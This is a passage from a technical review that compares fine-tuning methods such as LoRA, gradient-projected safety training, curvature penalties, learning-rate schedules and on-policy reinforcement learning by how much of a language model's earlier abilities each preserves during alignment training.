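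After running DPO on the clearer pairs, Chen and colleagues applied ComPO to 100 of the difficult ones. On AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for answer length, the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 32.9% to 35.8%, and that of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 23.9% to 26.2%. These are the best of five runs. The Mistral model's win rate on Arena-Hard, which doesn't correct for length, fell from 14.2% to 10.5%, possibly because its answers had become shorter.

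DPO had already done most of the preference tuning, so ComPO shows only that a tiny update can refine an aligned model. All the benchmarks tested conversation and instruction following, so higher scores on them can't establish a lower alignment tax.

### Random and gradient-chosen masks of equal size

Sun, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the choice of weights affects forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on code, medicine, law, mathematics and creative writing, in that order. In each model, they updated only 10% of the entries in the B matrices of a rank-16 LoRA adapter, or about 1.65 million numbers. They chose these entries either at random or by taking those with the largest average gradients on 64 general instructions. Small changes to the entries with the largest gradients affect the loss most.

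Restricting both masks to B was essential for a fair comparison. B starts at zero, so changing A has no effect at first. Every entry of A therefore has a gradient of zero, and a gradient-based mask selects only from B. An ordinary random mask would select from both matrices, which might itself cause a difference in forgetting.

Forgetting here is the average rise in loss on the first four tasks between learning each one and finishing the sequence. It averaged 0.294 with the random mask and 0.449 with the gradient mask. It was lower with the random mask for all seven seeds, and also in all four runs with Phi-2, a model from a different family.

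Part of the difference arose because the model learned each task slightly less well with the random mask, so it had less performance to lose. That doesn't explain the whole difference, because the final loss on the earlier tasks was also lower with the random mask in six of the seven pairs of runs, by 0.08 on average. Most of that gap came from the medical task, and the accuracy results were too uncertain to show which mask was more accurate.

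The gap may exist because entries with large gradients affect many tasks at once, so training on each new task overwrites what earlier training stored in them. Sun, Zhou and colleagues did not establish the cause. They found that the gradient mask concentrated on certain types of matrix, but spreading its budget evenly did not clearly reduce forgetting.

Forgetting differed by a third even though the number of trainable parameters was identical, which is good evidence that this number alone doesn't determine forgetting. The number may still matter, since in a separate comparison both kinds of mask led to less forgetting than an adapter with no mask. The experiment measured the loss of recently learned tasks, and a model's pretrained abilities may respond differently.

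### Building an adapter from safety features

A developer can also choose the directions in which an adapter acts, rather than choosing individual weights. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a language model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature has its own direction in the activations, and people can often recognise the concept it stands for.

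The SAILS method first compares how strongly each feature responds to safe and unsafe answers. It takes the directions of the features that differ most, reduces them to a smaller orthogonal set, and uses these as the starting columns of the adapter's B matrix. The columns determine what the adapter can add to a layer's output, so training begins with directions related to safety. An optional penalty discourages activations outside those directions.

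Wang, Ma and colleagues argue that ordinary LoRA has trouble finding such directions because a model mixes many concepts in the same activations. They prove that their method can recover all r safety directions with arbitrarily small error if the autoencoder separates concepts well enough. They also prove an error of at least √(r − 1) for an alternative that uses only the difference between the average safe and unsafe activations. But that difference is a single direction, so the alternative could never recover more than one of the r directions. The theorem doesn't rule out better methods that work on the activations directly.

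Gemma-2-9B trained with SAILS gave safe answers 99.6% of the time, 7.4 points more than with full fine-tuning, even though SAILS trained only 0.19% of the parameters. Its adapters had the same rank as the ordinary LoRA adapters, so the two methods differed mainly in where the adapters started. This supports choosing directions carefully when the aim is to learn safe behaviour. But a better safety score doesn't imply a smaller loss elsewhere, because answers to harmless questions may rely on the same directions.

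### Removing the harmful part of each step

Identifying the directions that do damage may be a more useful way to reduce the alignment tax. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate these directions during training with a method called orthogonal gradient projection (OGPSA), which uses full fine-tuning but removes part of each update.

Suppose L is the model's loss on examples of an older ability, and g_ref is the gradient of that loss. A small change Δθ to the weights changes L by approximately

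⟨g_ref, Δθ⟩

which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The result is zero when the two are at right angles, so a small update in such a direction leaves L almost unchanged. OGPSA applies this in four steps:

1. It calculates one gradient from examples of helpful answers and another from examples of truthful answers, using a pool of 200 examples for each.
2. It turns these gradients into two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, u₁ and u₂.
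3. It subtracts the safety gradient's components along those directions, replacing g with g − ⟨g, u₁⟩u₁ − ⟨g, u₂⟩u₂.
4. It updates the model with the result, and recalculates the two directions every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning or every 5 in DPO.

For example, if the safety gradient were (3, 4) and the only protected direction were (1, 0), the remaining gradient would be (0, 4). For a very small step, moving against this remaining gradient reduces the safety loss faster than moving in any other direction that leaves the reference losses unchanged. The guarantee doesn't extend to larger steps, where the curvature of the loss matters, or to abilities that the reference examples don't represent.

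Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse 10,000 harmful requests. In the table, jailbreak resistance is the StrongREJECT score under two attack methods. IFEval again measures instruction following, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

| Model and training | Jailbreak resistance | IFEval (%) | SimpleQA (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
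| Supervised, full | 90.5 | 57.3 | 0.8 | 72.0 |
| Supervised, LoRA | 95.5 | 51.4 | 0.7 | 71.5 |
| Supervised, OGPSA | 87.4 | 63.0 | 3.6 | 73.2 |
| DPO, full | 63.6 | 63.2 | 1.6 | 73.4 |
| DPO, LoRA | 69.0 | 61.6 | 1.0 | 73.4 |
| DPO, OGPSA | 72.6 | 63.4 | 3.4 | 72.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 56.6 | 67.3 | 1.9 | 71.1 |
| Supervised, full | 97.3 | 57.1 | 0.7 | 70.0 |
| Supervised, LoRA | 96.6 | 51.2 | 0.4 | 69.1 |
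| Supervised, OGPSA | 94.8 | 60.3 | 2.9 | 70.9 |
| DPO, full | 97.7 | 41.2 | 0.3 | 66.2 |
| DPO, LoRA | 87.4 | 59.0 | 0.6 | 69.6 |
| DPO, OGPSA | 85.9 | 63.8 | 3.1 | 71.6 |

In most of these comparisons, OGPSA preserved more ability but gave up some safety, so a shorter run of full fine-tuning might have done as well. The DPO results for Qwen are more convincing because OGPSA beat full fine-tuning on all four safety tests and on four of the six tests of other abilities, and trailed by less than a point on each of the other two. In the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, supervised fine-tuning lowered the IFEval score from 22.6% to 17.2%, while OGPSA reached 23.8% with almost the same resistance to jailbreaks.

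The paper's summary score exaggerates OGPSA's advantage. It averages the percentage change on every benchmark, so a small absolute change on a test with a very low starting score counts heavily. After supervised fine-tuning of Qwen, the average was 39.1% for OGPSA and 33.9% for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning would have had the higher average without SimpleQA, where the two methods differed by less than three percentage points.

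OGPSA hardly restricts capacity, since each step can still change all of the model's 7.6 billion weights, in any direction except two. Removing two random directions would have almost no effect, because a random direction accounts for only about one part in 7.6 billion of a gradient's squared length. Any protection must therefore come from choosing the right directions.

The results also depended on what those directions represented. In DPO training of Qwen, protecting only the helpfulness direction gave 1.9% on SimpleQA, while protecting only the truthfulness direction gave 3.2%. Calculating the directions only once gave 1.5%, no better than ordinary DPO. Differences in IFEval are harder to interpret because the score fluctuated by about 3 points when Sun, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of reference examples.

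The success of right-angled updates is also evidence against Steele's fitted law, in which forgetting is greatest when tasks are at right angles. But the two results rest on different measurements, because Steele compared whole subspaces of gradients from different tasks.

In both of Sun, Zhang and colleagues' supervised comparisons, LoRA lost more instruction-following ability than full fine-tuning, unlike in Mou and colleagues' experiments. The learning rate is a likely reason. Sun, Zhang and colleagues used a rate 100 times higher for LoRA (10⁻⁴) than for full fine-tuning (10⁻⁶), while Mou and colleagues used a tenfold difference. Training far fewer parameters did not prevent a large alignment tax when Llama went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO with LoRA. Its IFEval score fell to 16.8%, and its score on GPQA, a four-option science test, fell to 10.3%. Guessing would score about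 25% on GPQA, so the model was probably refusing questions or ignoring the answer format.

### Protecting sensitive weights inside an adapter

A penalty can discourage damaging changes without ruling them out. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, added one to LoRA and called the result LaLoRA. Its training loss is

new-task loss + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²

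where wᵢ is one of the adapter's trainable numbers, wᵢ⁰ is its starting value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ estimates how sharply the loss on older abilities would rise if that number moved away from its starting value. This is the curvature of the loss, which Sliwa and colleagues estimate by squaring the gradients on a small sample of old-task data. A number with a large Fᵢ is expensive to change, while one with an Fᵢ near zero can move freely.

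If the developer estimates the penalty at LoRA's usual starting point, it can protect only B. Every gradient for A is zero there, as in Sun, Zhou and colleagues' experiment, so every Fᵢ for A is zero too.

Sliwa and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K with rank-16 adapters, and measured older abilities by average accuracy on three tests of common sense and science. For comparison, they also penalised all adapter parameters equally, which is equivalent to setting every Fᵢ to 1. Stronger settings preserve more of the older abilities but allow less learning. The figures are averages of three runs.

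| Method | Older abilities (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA without a penalty | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| LaLoRA, strong | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| LaLoRA, mild | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| Plain penalty, strong | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| Plain penalty, mild | 63.3 | 24.8 |

The strong version of LaLoRA preserved 4 points more of the older abilities than ordinary LoRA, and their GSM8K scores differed by no more than the variation between runs. The plain penalty preserved as much only when accuracy on the new task fell by a quarter. LaLoRA mostly held the sensitive parameters still and let the others change, so learning the mathematics evidently didn't require changing the sensitive ones much. Estimating the curvature from one of the three older tests could also protect performance on the other two, which suggests that all three rely on some of the same weights.

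In this mathematics training, all five models had the same rank and number of trainable parameters, so neither can explain why some forgot less than others at similar accuracy on the new task. Training fewer parameters could still reduce forgetting indirectly, by making harmful changes less likely or by keeping the whole update small.

The result for the mild plain penalty suggests that keeping the update small reduces forgetting. This penalty recovered 2.4 of the 4 points with no loss on GSM8K, about as good a result as mild LaLoRA's, though it used no information about which parameters mattered. Model averaging also reduces forgetting without choosing between directions. Knowing which directions to protect made a clear difference only when the penalty was strong.

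## Learning rate and distance from the original model as rival explanations

Developers can keep an update small by penalizing distance from the original model or by lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Neither method reduces the number of trainable parameters. If full fine-tuning at a low learning rate preserves as much of the original model's abilities as LoRA does for the same gain, limiting capacity isn't necessary, and it may not be the reason LoRA forgets less.

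### Whole ranges of learning rates

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, tested this by training each method at several learning rates and comparing the resulting Pareto fronts. They pretrained a 123-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 8 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. They used four learning rates for full fine-tuning, and five for LoRA, with ranks of 4, 8, 32 and 128. Every 300 steps, they measured learning by the loss on new mathematics problems and forgetting by the loss on web text.

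For every LoRA model, there was a fully fine-tuned model that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Among the LoRA models, a higher rank generally gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting. The restriction hypothesis predicts the opposite of both results. With Llama-2-7B trained on the same problems, full fine-tuning also gave a better trade-off than LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256.

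These results seem to contradict those of Biderman and colleagues, whose LoRA models usually learned less and forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones. But Biderman and colleagues compared the methods only at the learning rate where each learned the most. A lower rate can avoid much of the forgetting in full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues reproduced the earlier pattern in Llama-2-7B by choosing each method's best rate for mathematics. At lower rates, full fine-tuning tended to learn more than LoRA and forget less.

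The comparison was fair to LoRA. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate, and its lowest rate here was ten times the lowest full fine-tuning rate for GPT-2 and five times for Llama, so each method was tested at a rate that was low for it. A more serious limit is that Liu and colleagues list LoRA settings only for mathematics. Biderman and colleagues also found no advantage for LoRA in mathematics, so a similar sweep on code or refusals could still favour LoRA.

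In full fine-tuning, the trade-off between learning and forgetting also depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Liu and colleagues pretrained one GPT-2 model with AdamW, the usual choice, and another with Muon, a newer one. Each model forgot least for a given amount of learning when they fine-tuned it with the same optimizer as in pretraining. Models fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimizer, learned reasonably well but forgot far more for the same amount of learning. All these runs trained every weight, so the number of trainable parameters can't explain the differences.

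Their explanation starts from an approximation. Pretraining ends near a minimum of its loss, where a small change to the weights has almost no first-order effect. The damage from an update ΔW therefore grows roughly as

forgetting ≈ ½ · average of ‖ΔWx‖²

where x is the layer's input when the model reads pretraining text. Even a large update does little harm if it hardly responds to those inputs. Pretraining with AdamW produces sparser inputs, with a few large entries and many small ones, than pretraining with Muon does. Liu and colleagues argue that each optimizer makes updates suited to the inputs it helped to create, and that LoRA's product of two thin matrices suits neither kind. Their proof relies on simplifying assumptions about both the inputs and the updates.

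### Why smaller steps preserve more

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 billion parameters each on data closer to alignment: Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. Every model lost some general ability, as measured by six tests. But among models that had reached the same training loss, those trained at lower learning rates lost less of that ability.

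To find out why, they measured how far fine-tuning had rotated the main directions of each model's activations. At the same training loss, higher learning rates rotated them further. Within a single training step, the rotation grew in proportion to the length of the step, while the improvement in loss levelled off. Suppose a step of length α rotates the activations by α units and lowers the loss by α − α²/2. A step of 0.2 then lowers the loss by 0.18, which is 1.1 units of rotation per unit of improvement. A step of 1 lowers it by 0.5, which raises the ratio to 2.

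A model's sharpness, meaning how steeply its loss curves around the current weights, has a similar effect, because a step of a given length overshoots sooner in a sharper model. Pretraining usually ends with a falling learning rate, which seems to let the model settle into sharper regions. Rofin and colleagues found that later pretraining checkpoints forgot more when fine-tuned at the same high learning rate. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting jumped at the point where the developers began lowering the pretraining rate, though Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved the falling rate is the cause. Two checkpoints of one model could therefore have different alignment taxes after identical fine-tuning.

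The experiment matched models by their loss on the training conversations, not by how they answered new prompts. Models with the same training loss may not be equally helpful, so the experiment doesn't quite compare the alignment tax at an equal gain in alignment.

### One learning rate, two strengths of training

The same learning rate can train a model much more strongly in full fine-tuning than in LoRA. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, measured the difference while studying where a model stores a new behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer everything in German. When a language model processes a prompt, it saves intermediate results, called the KV cache, and uses them while generating its answer. They replaced almost all of the tuned model's KV cache with the original model's and checked whether the tuned model still answered in German.

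The model stopped answering in German after training at low learning rates, which means the behaviour depended on how it had read the prompt, but it kept answering in German after training at higher rates. LoRA models gave 64% of their answers in German after training at a rate of 10⁻⁴, and fully fine-tuned models reached about the same share at 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the full fine-tuning rates by 7.7 made the two methods' curves of German answers against learning rate nearly coincide. Full-rank updates to only the matrices that LoRA adapts followed the full fine-tuning curve, so the difference came from the form of the update, not from training more of the model.

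Rank and learning rate also interacted. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the behaviour disappeared at every LoRA rank from 1 to 512. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, it persisted in 10% to 17% of answers for ranks up to 8 and in 65% for rank 512. By this measure, lowering the rank at the higher rate had much the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

The factor of eight comes from one behaviour in one model, and Loos and Eberle did not measure forgetting. If the factor holds more widely, it weakens comparisons that used the same learning rate for full fine-tuning and LoRA, such as Xue and Mirzasoleiman's refusal training and Lin and colleagues' reward experiments. At Xue and Mirzasoleiman's rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, full fine-tuning would have been as strong as LoRA at 4 × 10⁻⁴.

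Poorly chosen learning rates can also make one method look unreliable. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, selecting better rates reduced the variation between LoRA runs by two thirds. LoRA and full fine-tuning then performed within one percentage point of each other at classifying prompts.

### Where LoRA kept its advantage

Lowering the learning rate did not always let full fine-tuning retain as much of the original model's accuracy as LoRA did. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions and can therefore recognise many kinds of object without further training. Xia trained it on four narrower tasks with full fine-tuning or rank-8 LoRA, tried four learning rates, and chose the one that gave the best accuracy on validation images. Retention is the share of CLIP's original accuracy on CIFAR-100,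 a test with 100 kinds of object, that remained after fine-tuning.

| New task | Accuracy, full (%) | Accuracy, LoRA (%) | Retention, full (%) | Retention, LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images | 97.2 | 95.2 | 41.2 | 86.4 |
| Pet breeds | 88.3 | 89.9 | 21.8 | 97.7 |
| Textures | 71.8 | 71.2 | 21.4 | 85.0 |
| Traffic signs | 94.6 | 80.8 | 7.0 | 67.2 |

Traffic signs were the only task on which LoRA learned much less than full fine-tuning. On pet breeds, LoRA learned slightly more and still retained over four times as much. A mismatch in learning rates can't easily explain these results. On satellite images, the selected rate was 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning, a tenfold ratio close to the eightfold one that Loos and Eberle found. Even at the lowest rate tested, 3 × 10⁻⁶, full fine-tuning retained only 55.0%.

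Averaging the weights did close the gap. When Xia moved the fully fine-tuned weights halfway back to their original values, retention on satellite images rose from 43.9% to 90.8%, with an accuracy of 94.5%. These results are about as good as LoRA's, even though every weight in the image encoder had been free to change. The experiment therefore shows that LoRA can beat ordinary full fine-tuning across a range of learning rates, but not that preserving old abilities requires limiting capacity.

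The size of the weight change predicted retention poorly in some of these runs. Training only the last of the model's twelve blocks at a high learning rate changed the weights more than one of the full runs did, yet it retained 83.8%, compared with 22.3% for the full run. The best predictor was the similarity between the trained and original models' internal representations of images, which had a rank correlation of 0.96 with retention. Xia cautions that this is only a correlation. Xia also trained small models for only six passes over 1,480 to 1,880 images, so the figures may not carry over to language models.

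A language model experiment provides similar evidence, though with less control over the learning rate. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) trained a Qwen model on medical exam questions. Accuracy rose from 34.4% to 39.8% with full fine-tuning and to 39.0% with LoRA, a gap smaller than the variation between LoRA runs. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting it, increased by 44% after full fine-tuning and 17% after LoRA. LoRA therefore raised perplexity less for nearly the same gain in accuracy, but one result for each method can't show whether full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate would have matched it.

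LoRA reduced forgetting, but this was less useful when it also weakened learning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training BERT, a small language model, on several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but the fully fine-tuned model still had higher average accuracy at the end, 64.5% versus 59.5%.

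Among six methods that train few parameters, LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026). Another of the six, PiSSA, also trains two thin matrices but starts them from the strongest components of the original weights. It often caused more forgetting than LoRA, even at matched learning rates. The two methods have the same number of trainable parameters at a given rank, so parameter count can't explain the difference.

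### When a low rate teaches too little

A low learning rate can also leave the new task only partly learned. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on facts about 200 invented authors, which could not have appeared in their pretraining data. The table gives accuracy on questions about those authors and the average change in score on four tests of common sense, knowledge and instruction following.

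| Training | Qwen3-4B, new facts (%) | Qwen3-4B, older abilities (points) | Llama-3-8B, new facts (%) | Llama-3-8B, older abilities (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Full | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Full, low fixed rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| Full, with a penalty on weight change | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
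| Full, averaged with the original | 82.5 | −15.7 | 80.8 | −20.2 |
| Full, with FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

The low fixed rate prevented most of the forgetting but taught Qwen less than half as much. FINCH, the researchers' own method, avoids this trade-off by changing the rate during training. It's based on a bound on how much a model can forget in one step:

forgetting ≤ C₁η√L + C₂η²L

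where η is the learning rate, L the current training loss, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. A training step moves the weights by η times the gradient, and the log-probability of any old answer can change by at most a constant times that distance, plus a smaller second-order term. The gradient is itself no larger than a constant times √L, because it depends on the gap between the model's predictions and the training answers, which must be small when the loss is small.

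With a fixed learning rate, the bound is highest at the start, when the model is furthest from the new answers. FINCH sets the learning rate η in proportion to 1/√L, which keeps the bound's first term constant. The rate at a loss of 4 is therefore half the rate at a loss of 1. The bound doesn't prove that this schedule is the best, but the schedule removed nearly all the measured forgetting in Qwen without limiting which weights could change. LoRA removed less than a quarter of it.

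Surprisingly, the averaged models forgot more than the fully fine-tuned ones, unlike in the experiments of Lin and colleagues and of Xia. Prashant and colleagues chose each method's settings by accuracy on the new task, which may have favoured averages of heavily trained models. It may also have led them to pick late checkpoints from the full fine-tuning and LoRA runs, when slightly earlier ones would have learned almost as much and forgotten less.

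These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues because a lower learning rate can give full fine-tuning a better trade-off than LoRA at modest gains, yet not reach the highest gain in the time available. The choice of learning rate for alignment therefore depends on how much the model must learn, which may be little if it only needs to recover refusals it learned before.

### Distance in behaviour

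Smaller steps, weight averaging and penalties can all leave the tuned model closer to the original. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that this closeness determines how much a model forgets, provided that one measures it in the model's behaviour instead of its weights. Their measure is a KL divergence on prompts x from the new task:

distance = average over x of Σ π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

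Here π₀ is the original model, π is the tuned model, and the sum is over possible answers y. This version is the forward KL divergence, which averages over the original model's answers, whereas the penalty in PPO averages over the tuned model's answers.

The idea was developed in a small network that had learned both to classify pictures of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. The network answers the odd-or-even question with a digit, and any even digit is correct for an even image. Further training used only the digits, and the experiment measured how much worse the network became at recognising clothing. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer, while supervised fine-tuning trained the network to give one arbitrarily chosen correct digit.

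For a given accuracy on the digits, supervised fine-tuning forgot more. But when Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL divergence, the runs from both methods fell on a single curve. They compared how well several measures predicted forgetting, using R², the share of the variation that a fitted curve explains:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL divergence (averaged over the tuned network's answers) | 0.93 |
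| Total variation between output probabilities | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Largest singular value of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Change in activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

In language models, the forward KL divergence had an R² of 0.71. Some of the remaining variation may come from errors in estimating both quantities.

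The experiment did not test capacity, because every method produced a full-rank update and sparsity did not vary either. The updates from reinforcement learning looked sparse in bfloat16, but when Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training in 32 bits, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same. They therefore could not calculate an R² for rank or sparsity. The result is evidence against sparsity as the reason reinforcement learning forgets less, but it does not show whether a rank-1 adapter would forget less than full fine-tuning at the same KL divergence.

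They also changed the distance directly, in what they call the oracle experiment. In the digit task, one can calculate which fully correct distribution is closest to the original network's. It keeps the relative probabilities that the network gave the correct digits. Suppose that for an image of a 4 the network gives the digit 4 a probability of 0.3, the digit 8 a probability of 0.1 and the odd digits 0.6 in total. The closest correct distribution gives 0.75 to the digit 4 and 0.25 to the digit 8. Its reverse KL divergence from the original is ln 2.5, or 0.92, compared with ln 10, or 2.30, for always answering 8.

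Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers closest to the original model's caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Only the training answers had changed, so the disadvantage of supervised fine-tuning came from the answers it was usually trained on. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, but the closest correct answers can be identified only for the toy task. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a network on the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning, and both had the same trade-off.

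### Training on the model's own answers

Language models showed the same contrast between the two kinds of training. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, trying dozens of settings for each method. GRPO, with no KL penalty, improved the new skills and left scores on six older tests almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning lowered those scores as its accuracy on the new tasks approached GRPO's.

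Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model trains on answers it has just written. It also usually lowers the probability of wrong answers, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning doesn't do. To separate these two features, Shenfeld and colleagues tried all four combinations on the chemistry task. The on-policy methods stayed closer to the original model and forgot less, whether or not they also trained against wrong answers.

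The paper explains this result with a theorem for tasks where each answer is either right or wrong. Sampling answers from a model and keeping only the right ones gives the distribution closest to that model, in reverse KL divergence, among distributions that contain only right answers. On-policy training repeatedly moves the model towards such a distribution. Under idealised conditions, it converges to the policy closest to the original model among those that always answer correctly and that the model can represent.

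The theorem implies, though Shenfeld and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, that limiting capacity can't reduce the distance from the original model if unrestricted training already finds the closest perfect policy. Removing trainable parameters can only shrink the set of policies that training can reach, so the closest perfect policy in the smaller set is at least as far from the original as the closest one in the larger set. A limit can help only when ordinary training moves the model further than necessary, as supervised fine-tuning on someone else's answers often does.

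In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that on-policy data are the main reason models forget little during reinforcement learning. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, then measured the average drop in performance on the other tasks, which included two safety tests. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. Replacing GRPO with a simpler reinforcement learning method reduced gains on the trained task but did not increase forgetting.

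Instruction following is the tested task closest to alignment. Llama-3.1-8B improved on it by 25.2 points with supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers, but lost 27.8 points on other tasks. With GRPO, it improved by 18.4 points and lost 3.4. GRPO's smaller loss may be partly due to the model learning less, but the model still made almost three quarters of the gain with about one eighth of the loss.

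Supervised fine-tuning also worked well when the model wrote new training answers at the start of every pass through the data. Accuracy was about the same as with the larger model's answers, or better, and there was little or no forgetting. But answers sampled only once, from the starting model, were not enough. This is puzzling at first, because the starting model's correct answers are samples from the closest correct distribution in Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem.

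After general-knowledge training on its own answers, Llama-3.2-1B had a KL divergence of 39.3 from the original model and lost 34.6 points on other tasks. With GRPO, the divergence was 4.1 and the loss was 0.3 points. Repeated training on a fixed sample apparently carried the model far past the nearby solution. The learning rate was probably part of the reason, since a rate ten times lower reduced forgetting in such runs. But models trained at the lower rate were still less accurate on the new task, even after ten passes instead of two.

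On-policy training doesn't always prevent forgetting. In a simulation with simple probability curves, Chen, Razin and colleagues moved the new task further from what the model already did, and reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too. This could matter when turning a pretrained model into an assistant, which may require behaviour the model almost never produces.

### How far KL divergence explains forgetting

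Chen, Razin and colleagues also tested the link between KL divergence and forgetting, and found a correlation of only 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. A straight line with that correlation explains 27% of the variation, far less than the 71% that Shenfeld and colleagues reported. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve, and because the 27% comes from pooling tasks whose divergences range from less than 1 to more than 1,200, each estimated from 100 examples.

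Comparing runs on the same task avoids that problem, but KL divergence still predicted forgetting poorly within supervised fine-tuning. Chen, Razin and colleagues report both measures for two models on three tasks, with one supervised run trained on answers from the starting model and another on answers from a larger model. In four of these six pairs, the run with the larger divergence forgot less. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in all six cases. So KL divergence separated reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning but couldn't reliably rank two supervised runs by forgetting. Most comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning are between supervised runs.

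Where one measures the divergence may be part of the problem. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bound that uses prompts from the old task:

change in average reward on the old task ≤ B√(HD/2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 100 tokens, a divergence of 0.0002 per token limits the loss to 0.1. At 0.02 per token, the limit is 1, which is the largest loss possible with these rewards.

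A fine-tuned model could diverge little from the original on new prompts and still change its answers to old ones. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* concludes that a KL penalty on the new task can prevent forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old. Ouyang and colleagues' KL penalty failed to restore reading comprehension, which fits this conclusion.

Divergence on the new task is useful because developers can measure it without knowing which old abilities are at risk. It may track forgetting well when comparing methods on the same task, as in the digit experiment, and less well when comparing different tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger divergence on the new task disrupts older abilities.

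### Separating capacity from distance

Capacity limits may reduce the alignment tax only because they keep the tuned model's behaviour closer to the original's. If so, developers can get the same benefit without limiting capacity, by using a lower or adaptive learning rate, fresh on-policy answers, weight averaging or a penalty on change. In Prashant and colleagues' Qwen runs, for example, full fine-tuning with a simple penalty on weight change learned slightly more than LoRA and forgot less. Sliwa and colleagues also improved the trade-off between learning and forgetting in Llama-3.1-8B by adding a penalty to LoRA.

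Low-rank training can still move a model far from the original. In most layers of Mou and colleagues' models, LoRA moved the weights further than full fine-tuning did. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer's rank-8 adapters moved the outputs much further without a KL penalty than with one. The distance therefore depends on the training as well as on the adapter.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying rank and distance independently. Researchers would train one model to refuse harmful requests or follow preferences, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks such as 1, 8, 64 and 256. They would run each method with a wide range of learning rates and several random seeds, saving checkpoints often, including during the first few dozen steps. At each checkpoint, they would measure the gain in alignment, the scores on older abilities, and the KL divergence from the original model on both new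 and old prompts.

To separate the effects of capacity and distance, researchers would compare checkpoints of different ranks that have the same alignment gain and the same divergence from the original model. If the low-rank models still kept more of their older abilities, capacity would have an effect that distance doesn't explain. If the difference disappeared, distance would be the better explanation. Low rank might still be a convenient way to limit that distance, and researchers could check this in the same data by comparing the divergence of different ranks at equal alignment gain.

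Matching checkpoints after training could miss other differences between the runs, so researchers should also control the distance directly. They could vary the strength of a KL penalty at a fixed rank, then vary the rank at a fixed divergence. The digit task would be an easy first test because the correct answers closest to the original model's outputs are known. Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment would need only two more low-rank networks, one trained on arbitrary correct answers and one on the closest ones. If distance explains the forgetting, full fine-tuning on the closest answers should cause less of it than low-rank training on arbitrary ones, and networks that end equally far from the original should forget the same amount regardless of rank.

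## When too little capacity weakens alignment

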